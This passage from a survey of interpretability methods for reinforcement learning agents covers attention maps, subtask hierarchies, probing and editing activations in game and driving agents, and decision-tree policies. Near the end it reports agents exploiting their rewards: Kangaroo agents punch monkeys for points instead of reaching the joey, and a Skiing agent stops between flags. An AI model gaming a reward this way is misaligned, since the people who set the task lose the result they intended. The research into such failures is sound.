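Several recent methods add human material to make the learned skills recognisable. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (Rho, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) trained a simulated humanoid to develop a range of skills without a specific task. Methods that train without a task often reward skills for being easy to tell apart, which a humanoid could achieve by falling over in many different ways. Rho and colleagues therefore organise the space of skills around recorded reference movements. The humanoid learned to walk, run, punch and sidestep. It also learned variations on these movements.

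*Offline Discovery of Interpretable Skills from Multi-Task Trajectories* (2026) describes LOKI, which extracts skills from recorded demonstrations that have no subtask labels. LOKI first finds coarse segments related to each task, then refines them into smaller skills. The paper reports that the skills it found in a simulated kitchen were "strongly aligned with human intuition" and that a higher-level policy could combine them to reproduce the tasks.

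Emunds and colleagues give each skill its own reward, separate from the reward for the overall task. Their agent chooses a skill at every step, which would be a sign of collapse in option-critic. Here the record of its choices can still be informative, because each skill's reward defines its purpose, however briefly the skill runs.

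## Which parts of these agents remain opaque

An agent designed to be interpretable has one quantity that a person can read while it runs, such as a set of attention weights, the positions of ten patches or the name of a subtask. Critics object that this leaves most of the decision unexplained. One ordinary neural network computes the quantity from the observation, and another turns it into an action, so a person who reads the quantity doesn't know why the agent produced it or why it led to this particular action.

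The published designs clearly have networks both before and after the readable quantity. These networks may be easier to understand than a conventional agent, in which one network does the whole job, because they could be smaller or receive simpler inputs.

### The critique in print

Rudin and colleagues make the argument with an analogy about estate agents. One gives a price for a house without explanation, like a black box. Another says the price depends on the roof and backyard but doesn't explain how. An interpretable estate agent would go through the calculation, for instance by comparing the roof and backyard with those of similar properties.

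They criticized saliency maps, which they say are also called attention maps, mainly as used in radiology and other image recognition. They approve of networks that highlight part of an image and also show which part of a training image it resembles, because a person can then see how the network used the highlighted part. The maps of attention agents don't include this comparison.

Emunds and colleagues similarly complain that hierarchical agents don't show how they chose a skill. *Structure in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey, applies a more lenient test to designs that split an agent into parts. A design passes if a person can work through each part, or if the split makes the choice of action more transparent. The networks around an attention map are usually far too large to work through by hand, so a design that uses one has to pass by making the choice of action more transparent.

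Mott and colleagues acknowledge that their attention maps "do not necessarily tell the whole story of decision making", though they think the maps show some of the agent's strategies. Other designers make stronger claims. Tang and colleagues call their agents' policies "directly interpretable in pixel space", and Shu and colleagues write that their agent "can always provide a human-interpretable description of its choices". Listing each network's components is one way to check such claims.

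### Inside the soft-attention Atari agent

Mott and colleagues list the size of every layer in their agent, which is enough to estimate how many learned weights each part has. The figures below are such an estimate, not a published count, and they assume a game with 18 possible actions. (The main text of the paper mentions three convolutional layers and the appendix lists two. The estimate follows the appendix.)

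| Part of the agent | What it does | Learned weights | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision network | Turns the frame into keys and value vectors | 924,256 | 40% |
| Query network | Turns the memory's state into four queries | 135,840 | 6% |
| Attention step | Computes the maps and the four answers | 0 | 0% |
| Layers after the read-out | Turn the answers into a new memory state, action probabilities and a value estimate | 1,226,515 | 54% |

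The total is about 2.3 million. The main memory, in the last row, also determines the next queries, so the last part of the network influences the next maps as well as the actions.

These shares don't measure how much of the agent's behaviour the maps explain. The attention step has no weights to learn, so it would count for 0% even if the maps explained every action. A layer with half a million weights, meanwhile, may do something simple. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) proposes measuring policies by their running time and memory use instead, and finds that these measurements are meaningful only after the policies are translated into a common language. But even a good measure of a policy's complexity doesn't show how much one readable quantity inside it explains. The inventory is useful mainly for locating the parts that still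 need an explanation.

At each step, a viewer can see 2,160 weights in the attention maps, 540 for each of the four heads. The agent receives four answers, which contain 736 numbers in total. Of these, 256 encode position, and anyone can calculate them from the maps because the table of position encodings is fixed. The other 480 describe the content of the attended locations, which the maps don't show.

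The agent can take different actions with identical attention maps. In a made-up Space Invaders example, one head puts a weight of 0.9 on the location to the left of the ship and 0.1 on the ship itself. Suppose one entry of the value vector is 2 for an enemy bullet coming down, −2 for the player's own shot going up, and 0 for the ship. With a bullet in the left location, that entry of the answer is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8. With the player's own shot there, it is −1.8. If the later layers move the ship whenever the entry is positive, the agent dodges the bullet and ignores the shot.

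Both frames can have the same map because the map depends only on the queries and keys. Only 8 of the numbers that the vision network produces at each location go into the key. If those 8 encode only the presence of a small moving object, the bullet and the shot get the same weight. A viewer can tell from the frame which of the two is there, but not which of its properties the agent used.

The agent's memory can also change the action while the map stays the same. Training uses runs of 50 steps, and the agent repeats each action for four frames, so a run covers about three seconds of play. The agent can learn to use something it attended to at the start of a run, so a viewer tracing a single action to its source might have to examine 200 maps.

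### What a bright location contains

Each location on the grid combines information from a much larger area than the small patch of pixels a bright spot seems to mark. The first convolutional layer covers 8 by 8 pixels and moves in steps of four. The second combines a 4 by 4 block of the first layer's outputs, which together span 8 + 3 × 4 = 20 pixels. The recurrent layer combines a 3 by 3 block of the second layer's outputs, which are eight pixels apart, so each location spans 20 + 2 × 8 = 36 pixels. Neighbouring locations are only eight pixels apart, so a typical pixel contributes to about 20 of them.

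Nikulin and colleagues account for this when they draw their maps. They paint the whole area that feeds into each location, with brightness proportional to the location's attention weight, and add up the overlapping areas. They list the maps of Mott and colleagues as "raw", meaning that those maps show the grid of weights without this correction. With the correction, a single bright location would become a square of 36 by 36 pixels, nearly a quarter of the screen's width.

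Even that square leaves out the vision network's memory. At each step, every location in the recurrent layer also receives its neighbours' previous outputs, so information can travel one location further. The area that can influence a location is therefore

$$36 + 16n \text{ pixels}$$

across, where $n$ is the number of earlier steps included. With ten earlier steps, it is 196 pixels across, more than the width of the screen. Since Atari games run at 60 frames a second, this takes about two thirds of a second. A spot beside the ship could in principle contain information about an enemy that was at the edge of the screen a moment earlier.

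This calculation gives only the maximum distance that information could travel, and the trained network may keep it much closer to its source. But research on another agent suggests that information could travel far in practice. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that has the same kind of recurrent layer and plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. The numbers at a single location predicted what the agent would later do on that square, which depends on boxes and targets elsewhere on the board. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) examines the convolutional weights that such an agent uses to extend its plan.

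The threshold test of Mott and colleagues removed locations with small attention weights, but the vision network had already mixed information between locations. The remaining locations may therefore contain information from the removed ones, so the test doesn't show which parts of the image the agent used. A more direct test would be to erase an object from several consecutive frames and measure how much the value vector changes at a distant location with a large weight.

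### Inside the ten-patch agent

Tang and colleagues count 3,667 weights in their agent. The selector, which picks the patches, has 592 for the keys and 592 for the queries. The controller has the other 2,483, or about two thirds. A viewer can see the ten positions the controller receives, but not how it uses them. Even the designers could only guess why some of the positions fell on the status panel in DoomTakeCover.

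The selector is unusually easy to inspect. Each number in a key or query is a weighted sum of the 147 colour values in a patch, plus a constant, so its weights can be displayed as a colour picture of 7 by 7 pixels. Eight such pictures, four for the keys and four for the queries, show nearly everything the selector has learned. It is still difficult to predict the winning patches from these pictures, because each patch's votes depend on all the other patches in the frame.

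Tang and colleagues instead looked at the selector's results over 20 test episodes. The patches with the most votes contained the red and white markers at bends in CarRacing, and fire in DoomTakeCover. Patches near the boundary of the top 5% contained the edge of the road or the texture of a wall, and those with almost no votes were mostly featureless. This usefully describes the selector's preferences, but only in the two original games, and the agent trained on a noisy background learned quite different ones.

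A controller's size alone is a poor measure of how easy it is to interpret. The world-model agent in the same comparison has a controller with 867 weights, about a third as many as the patch agent's, but its inputs come from networks with over 4.7 million weights. Those inputs are compressed codes with no assigned meaning, so someone could write out the controller's whole calculation and still not know what it was responding to. The patch agent's controller is larger but easier to study, because each of its inputs is a row or column on the screen.

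### Inside the named-subtask agent

In the Minecraft agent of Shu and colleagues, each level that can give instructions uses an image encoder and a memory to reduce the camera image, the current task and the recent past to 256 numbers. The encoder and memory have about 1.5 million weights, an estimate based on the published layer sizes. Single layers then turn the 256 numbers into probabilities for the switch, the instruction and the next move. At the top level, the layer that produces the instruction has only about 2,300 weights. A person can read the instruction "Find blue", but the reason the agent chose it is mostly encoded in the 256 numbers.

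The instruction also doesn't show how close the choice was. The agent draws the skill and the colour separately, each from its own set of probabilities. An observer sees "Find blue" whether the agent gave it a probability of 95% or 40%. Displaying the probabilities would show how close the choice was, but not why the agent assigned them. The grammar is readable, but it is only one factor in the result.

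An ordinary network also produces every physical movement, whether or not there was an instruction. The claim that the agent can always describe its choices is therefore true of the subtasks it delegates, but only trivially true of its moves, because "turn left" names a move without explaining why the agent made it.

Shu and colleagues still had to infer some of the reasons behind the plans they published. In one plan for a "Get" task, the agent skipped the "Find" instruction because, they explain, it was already standing in front of the block. In another, it gave the same "Find" instruction twice, which they attribute to the first attempt failing. Both explanations are plausible, but people inferred them by looking at the camera images alongside the plan.

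This agent's structure makes the sequence of subtasks understandable, but not the choice of subtask or the movements. Saulières's description of hierarchical policies as "inherently understandable" therefore applies to only part of this policy.

### What one readable quantity can still settle

A bottleneck provides more than the estate-agent analogy suggests. A buyer who knows that the price depended *only* on the roof and the backyard also knows that the kitchen was irrelevant, and can check whether the estate agent measured the roof correctly. A post hoc saliency map can't guarantee that the features it leaves out were irrelevant.

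We can rule out explanations of behaviour most confidently for the ten-patch agent. Its controller receives only positions, so it can't have slowed the car by responding directly to the red colour of a sign. The colour could matter only by changing which patches the vote selected, and that is easy to check. In the Minecraft agent, a lower level that receives "Find blue" can't be responding to the larger task "Stack blue". We can rule out explanations less confidently for the soft-attention agent, because information can spread before it reaches the attention step and persist in memory afterwards.

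Partial knowledge may also be enough to fix a fault. When the patch agent drove into a fake lane, its patches were on that lane, so an engineer could start with the selector without understanding the controller. Rudin and colleagues regard interpretability as probably unnecessary when little is at stake or when a person can check the decision afterwards. A game-playing agent meets the first condition, but a self-driving car doesn't. They argue that a crash with no available reason would be a serious problem even if the car were very reliable. An attention map might reveal that the car overlooked a pedestrian, but it would be much less help if the car attended to the pedestrian and accelerated anyway.

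A third reply is that an investigator can study a small controller as a whole. In the patch agent, each selected patch has only 529 possible positions. An investigator could hold the memory and the other nine patches fixed, move one patch through every position, and record the steering each time. Doing this for all ten patches would take 5,290 runs of a tiny network, which a computer can complete almost instantly. The results would show how each patch's position affects the steering in that situation. They would not cover changes to several patches at once or other states of the memory, but they would answer some of the questions that the patches alone leave open.

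### The case for interpreting trained networks directly

If most of the network remains opaque, researchers might do better to study it as it is. In *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025) argue for direct interpretability, which means explaining a trained network by examining it directly, without changing its design or extracting a simpler model from it. Some methods measure which inputs matter. Others find examples that strongly activate part of the network, alter its internal numbers to see how the output changes, or trace the paths between its components.

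Advocates of direct methods argue mainly on practical grounds. These methods work on existing networks, including ones that would be hard to redesign, and researchers can use them during and after training. Interpretable designs, by contrast, are said to be difficult to scale to several interacting agents or to large pre-trained models, and their rigidity often reduces performance. A design that makes each agent interpretable may also fail to capture behaviour that emerges only when agents interact. Direct methods might identify agents with similar roles, decode messages between agents, or remove an unwanted behaviour without retraining.

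This position paper reports no experiments of its own, and Poupart and colleagues describe many of their proposed applications as speculative. Their claim about performance is only partly true of the agents examined here. The soft-attention agent had a higher median score than its baselines, though it failed badly on a few games, and the patch agent matched much larger agents. But these designs leave most of the network unconstrained, which probably helps explain both their good scores and their opacity.

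In 2021, Rudin and colleagues had already made a general argument against post hoc explanation. An explanation that is sometimes wrong makes faults harder to find, because an engineer can't tell whether the error lies in the network or in the explanation. It can also give a black box undeserved authority and discourage the search for a readable model. They think that search is often worthwhile, because many problems have a large set of almost equally accurate models, and a large enough set is likely to include a simple one. For high-stakes decisions, they recommend using an interpretable model wherever possible.

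Ringer and Tokio (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, similarly say that neural networks are typically not an option in settings that require verification and accountability. But they add that a policy written as explicit rules must also be compact enough for a person to read and simulate.

The objections of Rudin and colleagues apply most clearly to saliency maps and to simple models that imitate a network. They apply less well to experiments that change a network's internal numbers and record what the agent does, because these experiments don't replace the network with a second model. An investigator can still misinterpret what those numbers represent. Poupart and colleagues acknowledge such "interpretability illusions", along with the known faults of saliency maps. They call for better ways to evaluate direct methods, and note that researchers usually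 have no correct explanation to compare the results with.

A designer can build a bottleneck into an attention agent or a hierarchical agent, and an investigator can then use direct methods on the networks around it. The bottleneck may make that work easier by giving the investigator a small set of numbers to start from. In the soft-attention agent, these would be the 480 content numbers in the four answers, whose meaning can't be read from the attention maps.

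## What has been found inside the opaque parts

The 480 content numbers in the soft-attention agent are activations, which the network computes afresh for each input. Researchers have several tools for working out what activations represent and whether they affect behaviour. Most results come from game-playing networks that were not designed to be interpretable, though some of these contain the same kinds of layers as the agents described above. In 2025 and 2026, a few projects also examined agents with built-in attention or written subtasks.

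### Reading activations and changing them

Attribution divides an output among the numbers that produced it. A simple version multiplies each activation by the output's sensitivity to it. If an activation is 3 and the value estimate rises by 2 for every unit added to that activation, the activation's share of the estimate is 6.

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a network's activations to find out whether they contain a certain piece of information. The network itself doesn't change. A linear probe has a list of weights $w_k$ for each possible answer $k$, and scores that answer by taking the inner product with the activations $g$:

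$$\text{score}_k = w_k \cdot g$$

In a made-up example, a researcher uses a probe to predict which way an agent will next push a box from two activations, (2, 0.5). If the probe's weights are (1, 0) for "left" and (0, 2) for "right", the scores are 2 and 1, so the probe predicts "left".

A correct prediction doesn't prove much by itself. The probe may have worked out the answer from raw information about the scene, so researchers compare it with a probe trained directly on the agent's observation. The agent may also never use the information. To test that, researchers change the activations and see what the agent does. Ablation sets some of them to zero or to an average value. Editing gives them a more specific value, for instance by adding the probe's own weights:

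$$g' = g + w_k$$

Adding the weights for "right" changes the activations in the example to (2, 2.5), which raises the score for "right" to 5 and leaves "left" at 2. If the agent now pushes the box right, the activations evidently influence its pushes. Researchers can ablate or edit a network's weights in much the same way.

### Hazards in a platform game

One of the clearest demonstrations of these tools uses CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent must dodge buzzsaws and enemies to reach a coin in a randomly generated level. The agent is a convolutional network with no memory. Its only reward is for reaching the coin, so its value estimate is roughly its estimated chance of reaching the coin.

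Researchers grouped the activations in the third of the network's five convolutional layers into a few features, then used attribution to measure how each feature affected the value estimate. Some features responded to recognisable objects, such as coins, buzzsaws and enemies moving left. The analysis helped explain particular mistakes. In one level, the value estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for one step because the network had responded to a yellow-brown shape in the background as if it were a coin.

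The researchers then edited the weights by hand to make one version of the agent blind to buzzsaws and another blind to enemies moving left. They ran each version on 10,000 levels and recorded what the agent hit when it failed.

| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Blind to buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
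| Blind to enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

Each edit mostly affected the intended hazard. Enemies can change direction, which may explain the rise in the last row for those moving right. But the buzzsaw edit did not completely blind the agent to buzzsaws. When the researchers made buzzsaws invisible on the screen, the original agent hit them in 32.20% of levels, far more often than the edited agent hit visible ones. The network must have had other ways to detect buzzsaws that the analysis missed.

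They also suspected that readable features depend on varied training. An agent that always plays the same levels can memorise them, whereas one that faces new layouts has to recognise the objects. To test this, they trained agents on different numbers of levels, and two of the researchers judged what share of the features were interpretable. The average was 20% with 100 training levels, 14% with 1,000, 68% with 10,000 and 84% with 100,000. The share of new levels the agents completed rose from 63% to 99% over the same range.

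The judgements were subjective, and the two judges' figures for one agent trained on 100 levels were 52.5% and 8.75%. The researchers call the hypothesis "highly unproven". If it is right, an Atari agent's internals may be unusually hard to interpret, because Atari games vary much less from one run to the next.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, also had partial success. They studied an agent that had learned to reach a piece of cheese that was always near the top right corner of a maze. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. About halfway through the network are 128 channels, each a grid of activations laid out like the maze, and 11 of them tracked the cheese. Raising one activation out of 32,768 often sent the agent to the corresponding part of the maze.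 Moving the real cheese redirected it more reliably, so Mini and colleagues conclude that they had not found every part of the network that tracks the cheese.

### A Minecraft agent that attacks a villager

VPT, an agent that plays Minecraft, has 250 million weights and learned first from 70,000 hours of human play, then by reinforcement learning. Its 64 attention heads attend to moments in time instead of places on the screen, and each distributes its attention over the latest 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds of play. In *Interpretability in Action*, Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) examined how the heads distributed their attention while the agent worked towards making a diamond pickaxe, which takes it at least three minutes.

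The agent attended mostly to the last three or four frames and to a few earlier key-frames, such as one with a message that it had made a stone pickaxe. Jucys and colleagues suggest that the key-frames remind the agent which stage of the task it has reached, but they call this speculative. When they erased the agent's memory at every step, it barely managed to chop one log. This shows that the agent needs its memory, but not that the key-frames matter, since it lost all its earlier frames at once.

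One head attended mostly to every fourth frame. It kept doing so when the researchers showed the agent the same frame 1,000 times, so a regular pattern in an attention map need not correspond to anything in the game.

Jucys and colleagues ran an ablation test on VPT. Each attention head produces 128 numbers, 8,192 in all. They recorded 300 frames of play and replayed each frame once for every number, with that number set to zero. Removing a single number noticeably changed the probability of an attack only when the agent was uncertain, and had no real effect when that probability was close to 0% or 100%. Ablation therefore has its own limitation, because several numbers may support a confident decision and removing one leaves the others in place.

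Image networks often rely on misleading features, so the researchers tested whether the agent did too. They replaced a tree's trunk with a villager in brown clothes and used invisible barriers to keep the villager still under the leaves. In roughly 30% of episodes, the agent punched the villager to death, which takes about 20 punches. In one run it then opened its inventory, as it normally does after chopping a tree, although it had collected nothing.

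The attention maps alone would not have revealed this, because they give each frame a single weight and so show only which frames the agent used. A map over the screen would also have been ambiguous, since a bright patch on the villager could mean that the agent had recognised a person or that it had mistaken the person for a tree trunk. Jucys and colleagues also made saliency maps of a scene with both a real tree and the villager under leaves, and the maps were only slightly brighter on the tree than on the villager.

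One simple attempt at a remedy blocked any attack unless the agent gave it a probability of at least 99%. The agent then left the villager alone and could still chop a tree, but it got stuck when it had to dig through grass.

### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled room. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make the puzzle impossible. The agent that Bush and colleagues examined has no planning module and no built-in model of the game. It consists mainly of three recurrent convolutional layers, which process the board three times before each move. Earlier evidence that it plans came only from its behaviour. It solved more puzzles when researchers made it stand still for a few steps first.

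Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. "Never" was a possible answer. Each probe used only the 32 activations at that square in one layer and did far better than a probe trained on the observation.

The predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn as arrows on the board. Several routes grew at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some puzzles, an obvious route appeared first, and then a longer one that worked replaced it. When the agent had to stand still for five steps, the predictions became more accurate with each pass through the layers.

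To test whether the agent followed these plans, Bush and colleagues built puzzles with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the squares on the short route, and its weights for the appropriate direction to the start of the long one. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent then solved the puzzle by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the test with random weights of similar size.

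| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe weights | Agent's route, random weights | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results with random weights varied widely between sets, but the probe weights did better on average in every case. This is much stronger evidence than a picture of the arrows, because the edits changed the agent's behaviour in a predicted way over a whole episode.

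Those puzzles, however, were simple and made for the purpose. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) tested a similar agent on difficult puzzles from a standard collection. Their probe predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Editing the planned direction of a push had the intended effect 49.3% of the time. This rose to 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked without obviously ruining the puzzle.

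The probe for the agent's own steps had an F1 score of 0.72, but editing those steps worked only 7.1% of the time, or 20.7% in the more generous test. A probe can therefore predict behaviour fairly well from activations that have little influence on that behaviour.

Taufeeque and colleagues also explain why the agent often walks in a circle at the start of a puzzle, which looks aimless to someone watching the game. The decoded plans changed 60% faster during these circles than at other times. When the researchers trained an agent with a small bonus for standing still, it replaced some of the circling with standing still, but the total time spent on the two stayed the same. They conclude that the agent paces to gain extra computation before it makes a move it can't undo.

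### How the plan forms

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* describes how the agent's weights produce the plan. The researchers inspected all 96 channels in the three recurrent layers and found that 59 store future movements directly. In one channel, a high activation on a square means that a box on that square will move right. Researchers can therefore read the plan from these channels without a probe.

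The researchers tested the labels by erasing what the channels had carried over from earlier steps. Erasing this from the 59 path channels lowered the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, while erasing it from the other 37 channels lowered the share by 10.5%. The larger number of path channels doesn't account for the difference, because erasing 37 path channels chosen at random still lowered the share by 41.3%. Editing the channels for box movements redirected the agent in 86.3% of cases, slightly more than with the earlier probe. Editing those for the agent's own steps redirected it in 53.2% of cases, up from 20.7% with the probe. They explain that the probes had also given weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan.

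A plan begins when the network activates path channels next to the boxes and targets. Small grids of convolutional weights then extend each path one square at a time, straight ahead or around a corner. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations, which spread back along a blocked path and erase its last few steps, so another path can develop. If two paths start from the same box, each suppresses the other, and only the one with the slightly higher activation stays active. When the researchers removed the weights that cause this suppression, both paths stayed active.

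Knowing the mechanism also made it possible to predict the effect of a change. The agent had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. Multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4 helped it keep longer paths stable, and it solved a 40-by-40 puzzle. Four other networks trained from different random starting points had the same main mechanisms. Still, 21 of the 96 channels had no clear interpretation.

Researchers disagree about how much this resembles deliberate search. Bush and colleagues interpret the changes of route as a sign that the agent evaluates its plans. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a stored value for each competing plan but found none, so they tentatively concluded that the agent does not search by comparing such values. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* partly reconciles these views. The activations act somewhat like values, since the agent follows the path with the stronger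 activations, but they don't represent the penalty for each step. The agent usually prefers shorter paths because they connect a box to a target sooner.

An attention map could easily fail to show a plan of this kind. If an attention bottleneck followed these recurrent layers, and only the value vectors encoded the planned direction, the map would look the same whether the agent was about to push a box left or up. A subtask label such as "put the box on the target" would identify the aim but not the route, so it wouldn't change if the agent switched routes.

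The soft-attention Atari agent's recurrent vision network might contain such a plan. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in an agent with such recurrent layers that plays a small version of Pac-Man. In Ms. Pac-Man, the vision network might have computed a route before the attention step. The bright trails that Mott and colleagues interpreted as scanning would then show where the agent read the result. Probing the vision network could help distinguish these explanations.

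### Inside agents with attention over vehicles

In a small exploratory project in 2025, a researcher trained a driving agent using Leurent and Mercat's design and examined its weights to see which properties of a vehicle attract attention. Multiplying the weights that produce the query by those that produce the keys gives a table showing which pairs of properties raise or lower a match score. The strongest entries mostly involved the positions of the agent's car and the other vehicle, and the other vehicle's velocity. The researcher suggested that the agent might be computing something like a distance, but noted that this was unverified.

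The table also combined the agent's four attention heads, so it can't show whether they attend to different things. Testing the distance hypothesis would require changing the vehicles' positions while keeping the distance between them the same, then checking whether the attention weights changed.

In a larger study, *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained probes on driving agents to predict where other vehicles would be one to four seconds later, on a grid of squares 12.5 metres wide. One agent has attention over vehicles and road features and learned by imitating recorded drivers. Another is a simpler feed-forward network trained by reinforcement learning.

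Before a crash, the predictions for both agents concentrated near the agent's own car only in the last second. Jeon and colleagues conclude that the agents represent the dangerous vehicle too late to avoid it. The evidence is suggestive, but the probes were weak. For the imitation agent, their overall F1 score stayed below 0.10, though this was better than a probe on the raw input. The network may hold earlier predictions in a form that a linear probe can't read. The reinforcement learning agent also rarely crashed, so many squares of the grid had too little data.

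They then edited the activations for one vehicle to change its predicted position, and used a second probe to read the agent's planned path. The path changed in 36 of 59 scenes for the imitation agent and 37 of 58 for the reinforcement learning agent. Some edits placed the other vehicle in the agent's way, and others corrected a mistaken prediction. The plans often became safer in response. These are changes in a decoded plan, so they don't establish that the car would have avoided a crash.

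Attention weights on the other vehicle would not reveal a mistaken prediction, because an agent can attend heavily to a car while representing it as going straight when it is about to turn. Attention to other vehicles may not be a sign of caution either. When Jeon and colleagues removed all the other vehicles, which should have made driving easier, both agents left the road more often. The agents had apparently come to rely on the other vehicles for something besides avoiding them.

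### Subgoals without a hierarchy

A network can also develop subgoals its designers did not build in. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict the next action of agents that were visiting coloured locations in a set order. The training data did not label the subgoals, and the networks had only one level. Even so, linear probes could identify which location an agent was heading for, and their confidence grew as the agent moved.

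Kobayashi and colleagues then trained a small controller for each subgoal, which edits the activations $e$ by adding a multiple of them:

$$e \leftarrow e + Ue$$

Here $U$ is a learned matrix, and the original network stays unchanged. Switching the controllers on in the right order made the network complete sequences that were longer than those in training and ordered differently. Probes could read the subgoal all the way to the last layer, but control worked best from the middle of the network, so the best place to read a subgoal may be a poor place to change it.

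These controllers needed subgoal labels, so the researchers also trained a second network to produce controllers without labels. It learned to keep one controller active for many steps before switching to another, and the controllers corresponded to meaningful subgoals. This adds a higher level to an already trained network, but a person still has to work out what each controller does, as with learned options.

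Researchers have also begun to look inside π0.5, the robot model that writes a subtask before it moves. Work cited in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large set. Most of the features were interpretable, and changing them could steer the model.

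The paper's method, MIND, uses sparse features to explain why a robot failed, for example when its gripper closes short of a bowl. It fixes a feature at a chosen value only to verify that the feature affects the robot's actions. The same kind of test could help determine whether π0.5 uses its written subtask. A researcher could change "pick up the pillow" to "pick up the plate", note which features change, and then restore their original values to see whether the robot reaches for the pillow again.

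## Making the decision rule itself readable

Probing and editing a network can reveal parts of its decision rule, but each finding takes separate experiments and is often incomplete. Some designers instead build an agent whose rule a person can read, usually as a decision tree or a short program. The reader can then see how the agent turns information into an action, which attention and hierarchy don't reveal.

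### Objects, relations and a tree

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, describe successive concept bottleneck agents, or SCoBots. A SCoBot first turns the game frame into a list of objects, each with properties such as type, size, position and previous position. It then applies human-written functions to compute relations, such as an object's speed or the horizontal distance between two objects. Finally, a decision tree compares these numbers with thresholds to choose an action. In the game Skiing, for example, one SCoBot steered right because the horizontal distance from the skier to the left flag was more than 15 pixels.

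Decision trees are hard to train by reinforcement learning, so Delfosse and colleagues first train a small neural network on the relations and then fit a tree that imitates it. The tree replaces the network when the agent plays.

### The Pong case

In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. When Delfosse and colleagues followed a SCoBot's path through its decision tree, they found that the agent chose its move based on the vertical distance between its own paddle and the opponent's, and largely ignored the ball.

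The strategy works because the opponent's paddle closely follows the ball. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the correlation between their vertical positions was 0.996. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the paddle may be a more reliable guide.

To check this, the researchers hid the opponent but let it keep playing. Both the SCoBots and ordinary deep agents fell to about the level of random play, although a player who followed the ball could have continued as before.

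Removing the opponent from the list of objects corrected the fault. SCoBots trained without it could play both the normal game and the version with the hidden opponent, using steep shots that the opponent has trouble returning. In the normal game they averaged 17.5 points, compared with 17.2 for uncorrected SCoBots and 16.4 for ordinary deep agents. The correction therefore did not lower the normal score, and the fault had not been visible in that score.

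Saliency maps of the deep agents highlighted the ball and both paddles, but did not show how the agents used them. An agent that follows the ball and aims past its opponent would produce such a map, but so would one that uses the opponent's paddle to work out where the ball is. A built-in attention map would be ambiguous for the same reason. The tree shows the comparison itself, so a reader can predict that the agent will fail when the opponent disappears.

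A readable rule can still rely on a shortcut, however. A tree makes the shortcut possible to find, but someone has to read the tree and recognise the problem. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested agents on altered Atari games, most of them simplified. In Pong with an opponent that stops moving after it returns the ball, a DQN agent's score fell from 19 to −15 and a PPO agent's from 18 to −15. Across all the altered games, SCoBots had the smallest drop, about 20%, but still did much worse on several games. In a separate study with more than 120 people, players did better on the altered version of 13 out of 15 games.

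### Correcting other games

Delfosse and colleagues also "guided" SCoBots on other games by removing objects and relations they judged irrelevant, and sometimes by adding rewards.

| Game | Ordinary deep agent | SCoBot, unguided | SCoBot, guided | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 2,127 | 5,080 | 5,043 | 8,503 |
| Boxing | 90.3 | 97.1 | 69.0 | 4.3 |
| Kangaroo | 790 | 2,777 | 4,050 | 3,035 |
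| Pong | 16.4 | 17.2 | 17.5 | 14.6 |
| Seaquest | 837 | 1,055 | 2,411 | 20,182 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −23,004 | −6,530 | −4,336 |

The comparison makes SCoBots look somewhat better than it should. The ordinary agent scored 10,433 on Asterix and 13,297 on Kangaroo with an older version of the games and different training settings.

In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her captured joey, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points. Unguided agents learned to punch monkeys. Agents given an added reward for moving towards the joey completed the level.

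In Skiing, the researchers first rewarded the agent for being near the next pair of flags, but it learned to stop between them, so they added a reward for speed. Readable relations made both rewards easy to write, but didn't show in advance that the first one would go wrong.

### Copying a network into a tree

SCoBots get their trees from VIPER, a method for turning a trained network into a decision tree. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced the method. In this process, called distillation, the tree is the "student" that learns to copy the network, its "teacher".

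The simplest approach is to record what the teacher does and fit a tree to the recordings. But a tree that makes a small mistake may end up in a situation the teacher never encountered, where it has no example to follow. VIPER therefore lets the tree play, records what the teacher would have done in each situation the tree reaches, adds these examples to the data and fits a new tree. It repeats this many times.

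VIPER also concentrates on the situations where a mistake is costly. It samples each situation $s$ in proportion to

$$V(s) - \min_a Q(s, a)$$

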